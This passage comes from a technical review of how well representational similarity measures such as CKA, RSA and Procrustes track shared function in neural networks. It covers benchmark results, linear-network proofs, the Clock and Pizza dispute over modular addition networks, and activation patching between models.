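Ding and colleagues then correlated the distances between representations with differences in accuracy. The table shows the rank correlations for four sets of BERT models, where higher is better.

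| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining seed | Probe for whether a sentence answers a question | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Deleted components and pretraining seed | Probe for sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs that require reasoning about numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

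Procrustes was never far behind the best measure, although none of the three was of any use in the last row.

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, present a much larger benchmark, with 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Its six tests check whether a measure can:

- track differences in two models' accuracy
- track differences in their individual predictions
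- separate models trained on correct labels from models trained on randomised ones
- separate models according to how far they could rely on a shortcut planted in the training data
- separate models trained with different amounts of data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples
- give lower scores to layers that are further apart.

No measure was best overall. Linear CKA ranked first for language but eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Average cosine similarity after a Procrustes alignment ranked third for language.

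Of the six tests, the shortcut test comes closest to measuring whether two networks reach their answers in the same way, because the models learn to predict the same labels from different features. Several measures separated the groups perfectly for an image classifier. For BERT models trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, no measure scored above 0.64, where 1 means perfect separation. CKA scored only 0.38, and aligned cosine similarity scored 0.54. Aligned cosine similarity also did much better than CKA at separating models trained on randomised labels (0.99 against 0.59), but worse on augmentation (0.45 against 0.61).

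It therefore makes more sense to choose a measure by how well it detects the difference of interest than by its overall rank. All the models in the benchmark are classifiers, and five of the six tests use only their last hidden layer, so the rankings may not apply to single attention heads or MLP layers in models that generate text.

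## Similar representations with different functions, and the reverse

Even a similarity score well above chance doesn't show that two models compute the same thing. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved that very simple networks can compute the same function with very different representations, or different functions with the same representation. By "function" they mean the mapping from inputs to outputs, not the steps that produce the outputs.

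### The argument for two-layer linear networks

The network multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden layer, then multiplies the hidden layer by W₂ to get the output:

y = W₂W₁x

For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x. The hidden activations, however, are multiplied by Q. This doesn't change the RSM if Q is a rotation, but it usually does if Q stretches some directions more than others.

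For example, suppose a network receives two numbers, each 1 or −1, and returns them unchanged. In the simplest version, both weight matrices are the identity. Network A instead triples the first hidden dimension and divides the second by three, while Network B divides the first by three and triples the second. In each network, the output weights undo the scaling.

| Input and output | Plain network | Network A | Network B |
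|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 1/3) | (1/3, 3) |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (3, −1/3) | (1/3, −3) |
| (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−3, 1/3) | (−1/3, 3) |
| (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−3, −1/3) | (−1/3, −3) |

The cosine between the hidden activations for the top two inputs is 0 in the plain network, 0.98 in A and −0.98 in B. A and B return the same output for every input, but their RSA correlation is −0.48 and their linear CKA is 0.02.

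It is even easier to make networks with the same hidden activations compute different functions. Swapping the two rows of A's output matrix makes A return the numbers in the opposite order. This doesn't change the hidden layer, so the old and new hidden layers would be identical under every similarity measure.

### Four classes of solution

Braun and colleagues describe all the weights that minimise the training error and single out three smaller classes among them. In the table, the size of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries.

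| Class | What it minimises besides the training error | RSM |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | The size of the whole map W₂W₁ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | The size of the hidden activations plus that of W₂ | Unique |
| Minimum weight-norm | The size of W₁ plus that of W₂ | Unique |

They call a representation *task-specific* if the training data fully determine its RSM, and *task-agnostic* if the RSM also depends on which of the equally good sets of weights the network has. To show how much task-agnostic representations can vary, they took a task that links items to their places in a hierarchy and chose weights that solved it perfectly while arranging the items' hidden activations in the shape of an elephant. In the minimum representation-norm solution, however, items close together in the hierarchy had similar activations.

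The two-number example shows why small weights lead to a unique RSM. If W₁ stretches a direction by a factor q, W₂ has to shrink it by the same factor, and the two weights add q² + 1/q² to the sum of squared weights. This contribution is smallest when q is 1. The sum is 4 for the plain network and 18.2 for A and B. Rotating the hidden layer changes the activations but not the sum or the RSM, so small weights make the RSM unique but not the activations. Small weights also keep irrelevant information out of the hidden layer, because carrying it would increase the sum.

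Braun and colleagues then moved at random among weights that solve a task equally well. The RSA correlation between task-agnostic networks fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not their functions matched. Linear regression was no better at showing whether functions matched, because its success in predicting one hidden layer from another depended mainly on the classes of the two solutions. A task-agnostic layer could predict the hidden layer of a network with a different function because it retained so much information about the input. Even two task-specific networks with the same function had an imperfect RSA correlation if they came from different classes.

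A network might end up with a task-specific representation because it has to tolerate noise, but this depends on where the noise enters. Noise in the input reaches the output through the product W₂W₁, which Q doesn't change, so A and B are exactly as robust as the plain network. Noise in the weights is different. The hidden activations multiply any error in W₂, and W₂ multiplies any error in W₁, so large activations or large output weights amplify the noise. With the noise levels that Braun and colleagues chose, the part of the expected error that depends on the choice of solution is proportional to

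‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where X contains all the inputs. This is 10 for the plain network and 45.6 for A and B. Only minimum representation-norm solutions make it as small as possible, so robustness to noise in the weights forces the representation to be task-specific. Robustness to input noise doesn't, and neither does good performance on new data.

### Nonlinear networks and the reach of the proof

To test whether nonlinear networks have similar freedom, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to classify handwritten digits. After training, images of the same digit formed groups in its RSM. They then adjusted the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted digit for any training image.

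That adjustment preserved only the network's classifications, but they also made changes that preserve its outputs exactly, such as adding neurons with no outgoing weights, or multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. These changes were enough to produce a task-agnostic RSM. When noise was added to the weights, the altered networks mostly deteriorated faster than the originals, as the linear theory suggests.

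The proof makes no assumptions about the training data or how the network reaches its solution, but it does require linear layers, a squared-error objective and a hidden layer at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output. Because it leaves out the training process, it shows which solutions exist but not which ones training is likely to find. Deliberate optimisation produced the elephants, which would be unlikely to appear by accident.

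In a transformer, the argument applies directly to the 64 numbers inside a GPT-2 attention head, but much less to the residual stream because of the rescaling step.

### Features with little variance

Ordinary training can also produce a network that computes two features equally well but represents one much more strongly. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained a small network to answer two questions about lists of 32 binary digits. The easy one was whether a particular digit was 1, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The network answered both perfectly on new lists. But *Representation biases*, by Lampinen and colleagues, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the network's last hidden layer, and the hard feature only around 5%.

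When the activations are plotted on their top two PCA components, they form two clusters that correspond to the easy feature, with no visible trace of the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still answered the easy question perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to beat chance on the hard one. Training the network on additional easy features pushed the hard feature into even later components.

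The hard feature affects the network's output despite its low variance. Shifting the activations along the feature's direction could reverse the answer to the hard question for every input without changing any answer to the easy one. Reversing the easy answers took a larger shift.

The imbalance arises partly because networks learn easy features first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. The rest seems to arise because a hard feature can be computed in various ways, which spreads its variance over different patterns of activity. When the researchers also counted all the patterns of the relevant digits, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first.

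Factors other than difficulty also influence how much variance a feature explains. Features present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. In small transformers, features that the model had to output earlier tended to explain more. The bias toward easier features can also reverse, as in some image networks where an object's shape explained more variance than its colour, although shape took longer to learn.

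RSA scores can be misleading for the same reason. Networks trained on the same pair of hard features were less similar to each other than to networks that computed only easy features. A network trained on one easy and one hard feature was very similar to a network trained on the easy one alone. These comparisons used Euclidean distances, but cosine distances gave similar results. The shared strong feature in the four-input example suggests that CKA should be at least as vulnerable to this problem.

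The low similarity between the hard-task networks may be partly justified, though, because a network can compute whether exactly one of X and Y is true in more than one way. It can check that at least one is true and that they aren't both true, or it can check for "X without Y" and "Y without X" separately. Two networks that use different methods compute the same function but arguably use different algorithms, and a low score would correctly reflect that difference. This wouldn't justify the high scores between networks trained on different tasks.

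Giving every direction equal weight wouldn't solve the problem either. *Representation biases* points out that all but two dimensions of the small network's last hidden layer must be irrelevant to its answers, so equal weighting would mostly compare noise.

### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. It is an extreme case of a system that follows the same steps as another but whose representations look unrelated. Lampinen and colleagues use it to show that a computation doesn't need easily readable representations.

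For example, in a simplified scheme for single bits, the secret key is an odd number, here 101. Encryption adds a small random even number and a random multiple of 101 to the bit. Decryption divides the result by 101 and takes the remainder, which is even if the bit was 0 and odd if it was 1.

Two encryptions of 1 could be 714 (1 + 6 + 707) and 409 (1 + 4 + 404). Their sum, 1,123, leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 101 and so decrypts to 0, which is the "exclusive or" of 1 and 1. Their product, 292,026, leaves a remainder of 35 and decrypts to 1, which is their "and". Any logical calculation can be built from these two operations, as long as the random parts stay small enough.

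The number 713 is an encryption of 0, while 714 and 409 are both encryptions of 1. 714 is much closer to 713 than to 409, even though it has the same meaning as 409. Similarities between encrypted values are therefore almost useless for working out what the values mean, and two computers with different keys could go through identical steps but have unrelated representational similarity matrices (RSMs).

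There is no reason to think that trained networks encrypt their activations, and Lampinen and colleagues note that calculations on encrypted data are generally too slow for many practical uses. The example still rules out a general proof that systems with the same algorithm must have similar representations. Any link between algorithm and representation has to come from how networks learn or from what is efficient for them.

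### Symmetries in the inputs

RSA can also give different results for networks that differ only in how they line up with a symmetric set of inputs. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, begin with four neurons that encode a direction on a circle and have preferred directions spaced 90 degrees apart. Each neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the input, or zero if that cosine is negative.

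Suppose the inputs are north, east, south and west. If the neurons prefer these directions, each input activates one neuron, and the cosine between the activations for any two inputs is 0. If all the preferred directions turn by 45 degrees, each input activates two neurons equally, and neighbouring inputs share one of them. The cosine between the activations for north and east is now 0.5, while the cosine for north and south is still 0. A linear readout can recover the direction perfectly in both cases, but the CKA between the two networks is 0.82 instead of 1.

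The same thing happens in trained networks. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small networks to compress and reconstruct rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. The CKA between two networks fell as the difference between their alignments grew, with a correlation of −0.91. A network's alignment had no clear relation to how well it reconstructed the images.

The effect is usually smaller with more neurons. With eight neurons of the same kind, the turn changes the cosine by at most about 0.10, compared with 0.5 for four. But training can undo this reduction. In one experiment, 15 neurons gradually settled into only four directions, which kept drifting as training continued.

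The two alignments are equivalent only for tasks that treat all directions alike, so the difference could matter if north had a special meaning. Exact symmetries like this are probably rare in text, so this is likely a smaller problem for language models than the bias towards easy features.

### Agreement on familiar inputs only

Like the two sorting programs, two models can match on some inputs and differ on others. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers to predict which type of bracket closes next in sequences of nested brackets. They then simplified the vectors that an attention head compares to compute its attention weights, keeping only the directions with the most variance.

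A simplified model that kept four of the original's 32 dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original still did almost perfectly, but the simplified model's predictions often differed from the original's. The four dimensions seemed to capture coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and to lose finer distinctions that the original needed for new arrangements.

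Simplifying a model can sometimes make it generalise better. Forcing the head to attend only to its highest-scoring token slightly improved accuracy on nesting deeper than the model had seen in training. This is still a mismatch with the original model, and anyone studying the simplified version would overestimate how well the original generalises.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained to predict Java code. Simplified versions agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. For words that had appeared earlier in the code, simplifying one attention head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the other languages. Java with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, so new inputs don't necessarily expose a difference.

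### Reasons to expect representation to track function

A model's function does partly limit its representations. Suppose two language models with the same final width give every token exactly the same probability in every context. If their activations and output weights use all the available dimensions, their last-layer activations are the same up to an invertible linear map. The activations can therefore differ by the matrix Q, but not by a nonlinear map.

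Real models never match exactly, and the guarantee can fail when they nearly match. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved this for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Their construction rearranges which tokens are neighbours. One model might place contexts ending in "cat" next to those ending in "dog", and another might place them next to those ending in "Tuesday". If both models are almost certain of the right token, their outputs differ only in the tiny probabilities of wrong tokens, which barely affect the KL divergence, even though no linear map relates the models' activations.

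A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), showed that closeness in logits does guarantee similar last layers, as measured by CCA. A small KL divergence also gives a guarantee if no probability is too close to zero, but that guarantee is too weak to be useful. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the bound on the squared distance between logits is at least 23 million times the KL divergence.

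This matters for distillation, which usually minimises the KL divergence. In experiments on synthetic data and images, students trained to match the teacher's logits preserved more of its linear structure than students trained to minimise the KL divergence. So copied layers are a more likely explanation than matched outputs for why DistilGPT2's activations resemble GPT2's.

Training may also favour solutions in which networks that compute the same function have similar representations. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) studies linear networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of data. The randomness acts like a penalty on large gradients. Stretching the hidden layer with Q makes the gradients larger for one weight matrix and smaller for the other, and the penalty is smallest at a single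 balance between them. Two networks that learn the same target therefore end up with the same representation up to rotation and scale, even if their widths and depths differ. Almost none of the solutions with the lowest error have this property.

The result fails under several common conditions, including weight decay, which penalises large weights and is standard in training language models. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), where the proof first appeared, also shows that weight decay prevents a universal representation. This is compatible with Braun and colleagues' finding that small weights lead to a unique RSM, because their RSM is unique for a given set of training inputs, while Ziyin and Chuang allow each network to receive a differently transformed version of the inputs. For two networks of the same design trained on the same data, weight decay should help make their RSMs similar.

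Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that if two layers contain exactly the same information about the input, they can support every task that depends on the input equally well. The reverse doesn't hold, because layers that support one task equally well may differ in information that the task doesn't need. The proof assumes an ideal readout, so it concerns what later layers could do, not what they do. For example, network A and its version with swapped outputs have layers that contain exactly the same information about the input, but their outputs differ.

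Comparing activations can still rule out hypotheses. Suppose one model sorts numbers by counting how many others are smaller. If another model's activations contain no information about that count at any layer, it can't be using the same method. A failed probe is evidence that the information is missing, but not proof, because the information may be in a form the probe can't detect. As Lampinen and colleagues point out, the network with two features resembled the easy-only network because the two shared a computation. It would be a mistake to conclude from this resemblance that they shared every computation.

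### Direct cosine between a model and its descendant

Most of these results concern networks with no common starting point. For a fine-tuned copy, Q starts as the identity. An original and its copy would be unlikely to differ as much as networks A and B, whose activations have a direct cosine of only 0.22 on every input. A low cosine is therefore better evidence of a real change between an original and its copy than between separately trained models. It isn't conclusive, because long training can move the activations without changing the function, as Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show with drifting neurons.

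High cosines are less informative, because models that share weights have them before any fine-tuning. If fine-tuning changes only the later layers, the activations in earlier layers have a cosine of exactly 1 however much the model's behaviour changes. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) directly compared successive checkpoints of one model at an early, a middle and a late layer, on text about carrying digits in arithmetic. The largest changes were in the late layer, just before the carried value in the text, so a comparison at the early layer alone could easily have missed them.

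The bias towards easy features also affects cosine similarity. Suppose a hard feature accounts for 5% of the variance in a model's activations, and fine-tuning removes it completely while leaving everything else unchanged. The flattened cosine between the centred activations is √0.95, or about 0.97, which is higher than the 0.928 for the last MLPs of BERT and DistilBERT. If fine-tuning instead reversed the feature's sign, so that a later layer gave the opposite answer, the cosine would still be 0.90. Without centring, both figures would usually be higher.

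When two models share coordinates, examining the difference between their activations is often more useful than measuring its size. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at each token position. It then adds a scaled-up version of the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as the model generates text, and measures how closely that text resembles the fine-tuning data.

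## The dispute over modular addition networks

Modular addition is the best-studied task for which researchers can write down the algorithms a trained network might be using. The task is to add two whole numbers, a and b, and give the remainder after dividing by n. With n = 12, this is clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2. Most of the networks in the dispute use n = 59, which gives 3,481 input pairs and 59 possible answers.

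### Numbers on circles

Trained networks often place the numbers on circles, with the embedding

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/n

The whole number k is the *frequency*. It sets how far around the circle the embedding moves when a increases by 1. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies, each in its own plane.

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) proposes that the circles form because the output weights first settle into evenly spaced directions in a plane, and training then moves the embeddings into the same plane. If this is right, the circles come from the task and the training process, so finding them in two networks is weak evidence that the networks share an algorithm.

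### Clock and Pizza

The "Clock" algorithm adds the two angles. It multiplies the coordinates of the embeddings and combines the products:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = cos wa sin wb + sin wa cos wb

The network gives each candidate answer c the logit cos w(a + b − c), which is highest for the correct answer. Attention can do the multiplication this requires, because it multiplies value vectors by weights that depend on the tokens. Neel Nanda and co-authors described this algorithm in 2023 after reverse-engineering a small transformer.

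The "Pizza" algorithm averages the two vectors instead:

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the lines divide the disc into slices. The line's angle is only half of what the answer requires. An MLP layer can double it using absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero), because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The resulting logit is approximately

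|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

Here are both algorithms for 9 + 5 with n = 12 and k = 1, so that each number is worth 30 degrees.

| Step | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of 9 and 5 | (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.50) | (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.50) |
| Combine them | Multiply: (0.50, 0.87) | Average: (−0.43, −0.25) |
| Angle | 60° | 210° |
| Double the angle | Not needed | (0.18, 0.35), at 63° |
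| Nearest number | 2 | 2 |

Pizza fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The average of 9 and 3 is the centre, and so is the average of 8 and 2, although the sums modulo 12 are 0 and 10. When n is 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs are nearly so, and their averages are very close to the centre. A network can compensate by using more circles, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

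### The case for two algorithms

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on modular addition. Model A had constant attention, which gives every token the same weight and so can't multiply the inputs. Model B had ordinary trainable attention. PCA of the embeddings showed circles in both models, so the researchers looked for differences in how the logits behaved.

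The first measure, *gradient symmetricity*, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. It is the cosine similarity between the gradients of the logit for c with respect to the two embeddings, averaged over random choices of a, b and c. In Pizza only the sum of the embeddings matters, so the gradients are identical and the score is 1. In a Clock with a single circle, the cosine is cos w(a − b), which averages 0 over all pairs. Model A scored 0.99, and Model B scored 0.33, which is some way from a pure Clock.

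The other measure, *distance irrelevance*, uses the extra factor in Pizza's logits, which depends on a − b. It takes the standard deviation of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference, averages this over all differences, and divides by the standard deviation over all pairs. A low score means the difference between the inputs largely determines the logit. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85.

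Zhong and colleagues also removed all but one circle from the embeddings. The Pizza formula then explained 99% of the variance in Model A's logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Model A's accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a − b, while Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b.

"The Clock and the Pizza" did not find a clean division between architectures. Some networks appeared to combine both algorithms when the strength of attention was varied. One wide transformer with full attention scored as a Pizza, and another showed a Pizza-like pattern early in training that later faded.

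### PCA of neurons with the same frequency

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the two kinds of transformer use the same algorithm. They recorded the value of each neuron in the first MLP layer before ReLU for all 3,481 input pairs, and used a Fourier transform to find each neuron's main frequency. They then grouped the neurons by frequency and ran PCA on each group, with a separate row for each input pair, unlike the plots of mean token activations, which average over inputs.

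They applied the method to Zhong and colleagues' published models. In both the Pizza model and the Clock model, two components explained over 99% of the variance, and the points formed a disc, as expected from vector addition. The exception was a network without attention that received the two embeddings concatenated (joined end to end) instead of added. Four components each explained about 25% of its variance, and its points formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

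Their theorem explains the two shapes. It assumes that each neuron computes the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b:

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

The phases φ₁ and φ₂ set where each wave peaks. If both equal φ, the expression becomes

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

Every neuron in the group is then a mixture of the same two numbers, the coordinates of E_a + E_b, and the result is a disc. If the phases differ from neuron to neuron, describing the group takes all four of cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. These give one circle for a and another for b, which together make a torus. Adding the two circles' coordinates projects the torus linearly onto the disc.

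Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that Clock's circle of summed angles can't occur under these assumptions. This follows directly from the assumed form, a wave in a plus a wave in b, because the circle requires products of the two waves. The important evidence is that neurons in trained networks fit that form.

The theorem also counts any difference in phase as a torus, whereas the PCA result changes gradually as the difference grows. If a neuron's two phases differ by Δ, in either direction equally often, the disc accounts for cos²(Δ/2) of the variance. A share above 99% means the phases typically differ by less than about 11 degrees. If the phases are unrelated, the share is 50% and the variance is split equally among four components, as in the concatenated network.

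### What the phases do to the logits

Networks whose phases are independent can also solve the task. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) and *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) both prove that idealised ReLU networks of this kind become perfectly accurate as the number of neurons grows. Averaging over the phases gives logits proportional to cos w(a + b − c), which is Clock's formula, although ReLU rather than attention combines the inputs. If the two phases are equal, the same calculation gives Pizza's formula, including the factor that depends on a − b.

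The concatenated networks have low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance, like a Clock, but they lack the attention that a Clock uses to multiply. This weakens the case that Zhong and colleagues' measures identify a Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the measures only detect whether the phases differ.

That doesn't fully explain Model B. If its neurons receive little more than a disc, their contribution to the logits should depend on a − b, yet Model B's accuracy with a single circle did not. The remaining variance, under 1%, may matter more than its size suggests, as with the hard features that Lampinen and colleagues studied. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that a few neurons in the trainable-attention networks respond to a + b directly. Alternatively, attention may compute the product, and the residual stream may carry it straight to the output. PCA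 of the MLP's neurons would miss anything carried this way. Blocking this route or running PCA on the attention output would help settle the question.

### Statistics over many networks

To go beyond single examples, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 one-layer networks. The main text gives this number as the total, but an appendix gives it as the number per architecture. For each neuron, they recorded the input pair (a, b) that activated it most. If a neuron's two phases are equal, this pair lies on the line a = b. The pairs clustered near that line for both kinds of transformer but spread widely for the concatenated networks.

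They compared architectures using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 for identical distributions. The table shows their results for this measure and the two older ones.

| Trainable attention compared with | Most activating pair | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant attention | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Added embeddings, no attention | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
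| Concatenated embeddings, no attention | 0.17 | 1.24 | 1.10 |

In every column, the two transformers are closer to each other than the trainable one is to either of the other networks. But the paper overstates the similarity when it says the two transformers are very close on all metrics, given the 0.78 for gradient symmetricity. All the differences are statistically significant. Discrepancies in different columns are only roughly comparable, because the method adjusts its scale to each pair of distributions.

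For networks with one to three layers, they also counted the holes in each group's shape. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and an enclosed space. In both transformers, the shapes in the first layer were mostly discs, and those in later layers were discs or circles. The test is coarse because any solid blob has the same counts as a disc.

### The approximate Chinese Remainder algorithm

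In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose that all these networks share a more abstract algorithm. The algorithm is named after the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, a number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 must be 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14. If it also leaves 4 when divided by 5, it must be 14, because the only other numbers in the range that do so are 4 and 9, which aren't on the first list.

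A prime such as 59 can't be split up this way. Instead, each frequency gives higher scores to the numbers near the correct answer on its own circle. The network adds up these scores, and only the correct answer scores highly on every circle.

Model A's main frequencies were 17, 3 and 44. If we leave out Pizza's extra factor, each frequency adds 1 to the correct answer's logit, for a total of 3. An answer that is too high by 7 gets 0.99 from frequency 17, so that frequency alone barely separates it from the correct answer. But it gets −0.62 from frequency 3 and 0.19 from frequency 44, so its total is only 0.56.

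McCracken and colleagues use an approximate argument to show that the number of frequencies needed for a clear lead grows only with the logarithm of n. About ln n randomly chosen frequencies, or four for n = 59, should be enough about half the time. In trained networks, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve for values of n into the thousands.

They also replaced neurons' values with fitted waves, and accuracy stayed at 100% over a wide range of training settings. This is better evidence than a good fit alone. In the later layers of transformers, the fits had to include waves that depend on a + b.

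The evidence for the comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem is mixed. With n = 66, networks tended to use frequencies that share a factor with n, as the theorem would suggest. With n = 91, 100,000 training runs showed no such tendency. "Combining waves of several frequencies" would describe the shared method just as well, and Zhong and colleagues had already reported that both of their models combine several circles.

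### How finely to define the algorithm

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an algorithm. McCracken and colleagues use the word for the whole network's strategy, and accept that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can carry it out. Zhong and colleagues use it for the steps within one frequency. Like the two sorting programs, the networks are the same at some levels of description and different at others.

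| Description | Networks that fit it |
|---|---|
| Returns (a + b) mod 59 | All |
| Adds waves of several frequencies that all peak at the correct answer | All |
| First-layer neurons respond mainly to E_a + E_b | Both kinds of transformer, but not the concatenated network |
| Attention multiplies the two embeddings | At most the transformers with trainable attention |

In a workshop abstract, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues say that both kinds of transformer contain Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like interactions in later layers and the logits. This seems fairer than saying one side was simply wrong. Zhong and colleagues do not appear to have published a response.

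The result also depends on which activations are compared. PCA can show circles in the embeddings of all these networks, and it shows a ring or circle in the logits of each. Only the first-layer neurons distinguish the concatenated network from the transformers. CKA also varies by layer. PaperNotes' *On The Geometry and Topology of Representations*, a summary of the version published in 2026, lists a CKA of 0.97 between the first layer of the trainable-attention networks and an ideal disc, and 0.01 between that layer and Clock's circle. At the logits, the CKA with Clock's circle is 0.94.

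Embedding plots also need careful interpretation. Zhong and colleagues classed only 34% of their one-layer transformers as circular and left the rest out of their main comparison. McCracken and colleagues show that plotting two principal components with different frequencies gives a Lissajous curve even when each frequency has its own circle. This can't fully explain why the remaining networks were classed as non-circular, because Zhong and colleagues' test checks each component separately. But a component that mixes two frequencies of nearly equal variance would fail the test.

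*Attacking the Representation Manifold* (2026) uses the shared, frequency-based description to predict which small changes to the embeddings will make a network fail. Changes restricted to the network's own frequencies worked about as well as unrestricted ones, and attacks transferred better between networks that shared more frequencies. These results support that description, but they don't favour Clock or Pizza, since both rely on the same frequencies.

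Circles can be misleading in large language models too. According to Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator*, Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. It uses the circles in its activations to represent the ordinary numbers in this sum, not to move halfway around a circle of twelve months.

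## Testing a match by intervening on the models

The most direct test of a claimed match between two models is to move an activation from one model into the other. If the receiving model responds as it would to its own activation, its later layers can use either one. Plots like those of Llama's circles can't show how a model uses an activation.

### Patching an activation from one model into another

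Suppose models A and B have shared coordinates, and a researcher claims that an MLP layer in A matches one in B. The test has these steps:

1. Choose two prompts with the same layout but different answers, such as number sequences that continue with 5 and with 9.
2. Run B on both prompts and record the logit of 5 minus the logit of 9 each time.
3. Run A on the "5" prompt and save the layer's activation at the last token.
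4. Run B on the "9" prompt again, but replace the matching layer's activation with the saved one. B's later layers compute the rest as usual.
5. Measure how far B's logit difference has moved.

*Test, then Route* (2026), which patches within single models, expresses the movement as a fraction:

R = (patched − base) / (donor − base)

When A's activation is patched into B, "base" is B's logit difference on the "9" prompt and "donor" is B's logit difference on the "5" prompt. If these are −4 and 4, and the patch raises the logit difference from −4 to −1, R is 3/8 = 0.375. One layer rarely determines the whole answer, so R is best compared with the value from patching in B's own activation from the "5" prompt. If that value is 0.5, A's activation is three-quarters as effective as B's own.

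A patch can also change the answer by breaking the model. *Test, then Route* therefore counts an answer as reversed only if the two candidate answers together still have at least 30% of the probability. When patching between two checkpoints, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* subtracts the effect of a patch from the same arithmetic problem. That effect measures the disruption from crossing between models. In the example, if A's activation from the "9" prompt moved B from −4 to −3.6, that 0.4 would be subtracted from the 3 logits, leaving 2.6.

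Using one prompt for both models works only if they behave differently on it. If both give the same answer, a patch leaves that answer unchanged whether the layers match or the patched model ignores the layer. *Weight Patching* (2026) compares a base model with a specialised version of it, so it can insert the specialised model's activation into the base model on the same prompt and check whether the missing signal appears.

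*Represented but misread* (2026) used patching to locate a difference between the open model OLMo 2 and its fine-tuned version. On textbook summaries, the base model scored −0.12 on the study's measure and the fine-tuned model −0.50. Swapping activations between the models at the tokens of the text hardly changed either score at any layer. Swapping them at the tokens after the text, at layer 14, moved the base model to −0.59 and the fine-tuned model to −0.02. The two models' representations of the text were therefore interchangeable for this score, and the models differed in how they used them.

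Hybrids can also behave like neither model. In Apertus, the study's other model, the base version scored −0.48 when given activations from the fine-tuned version, which itself scored only −0.04.

A patch may improve the answer without carrying anything specific to the input. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Current-Vector Selectivity in Cross-Model Residual Transfer*, tested this by sending vectors between language models through learned maps and adding them to the receiving model's residual stream. They used the correct labels to point each vector towards the right answer, then compared the current story's vector with a vector scaled to the same length from another story that had the same answer.

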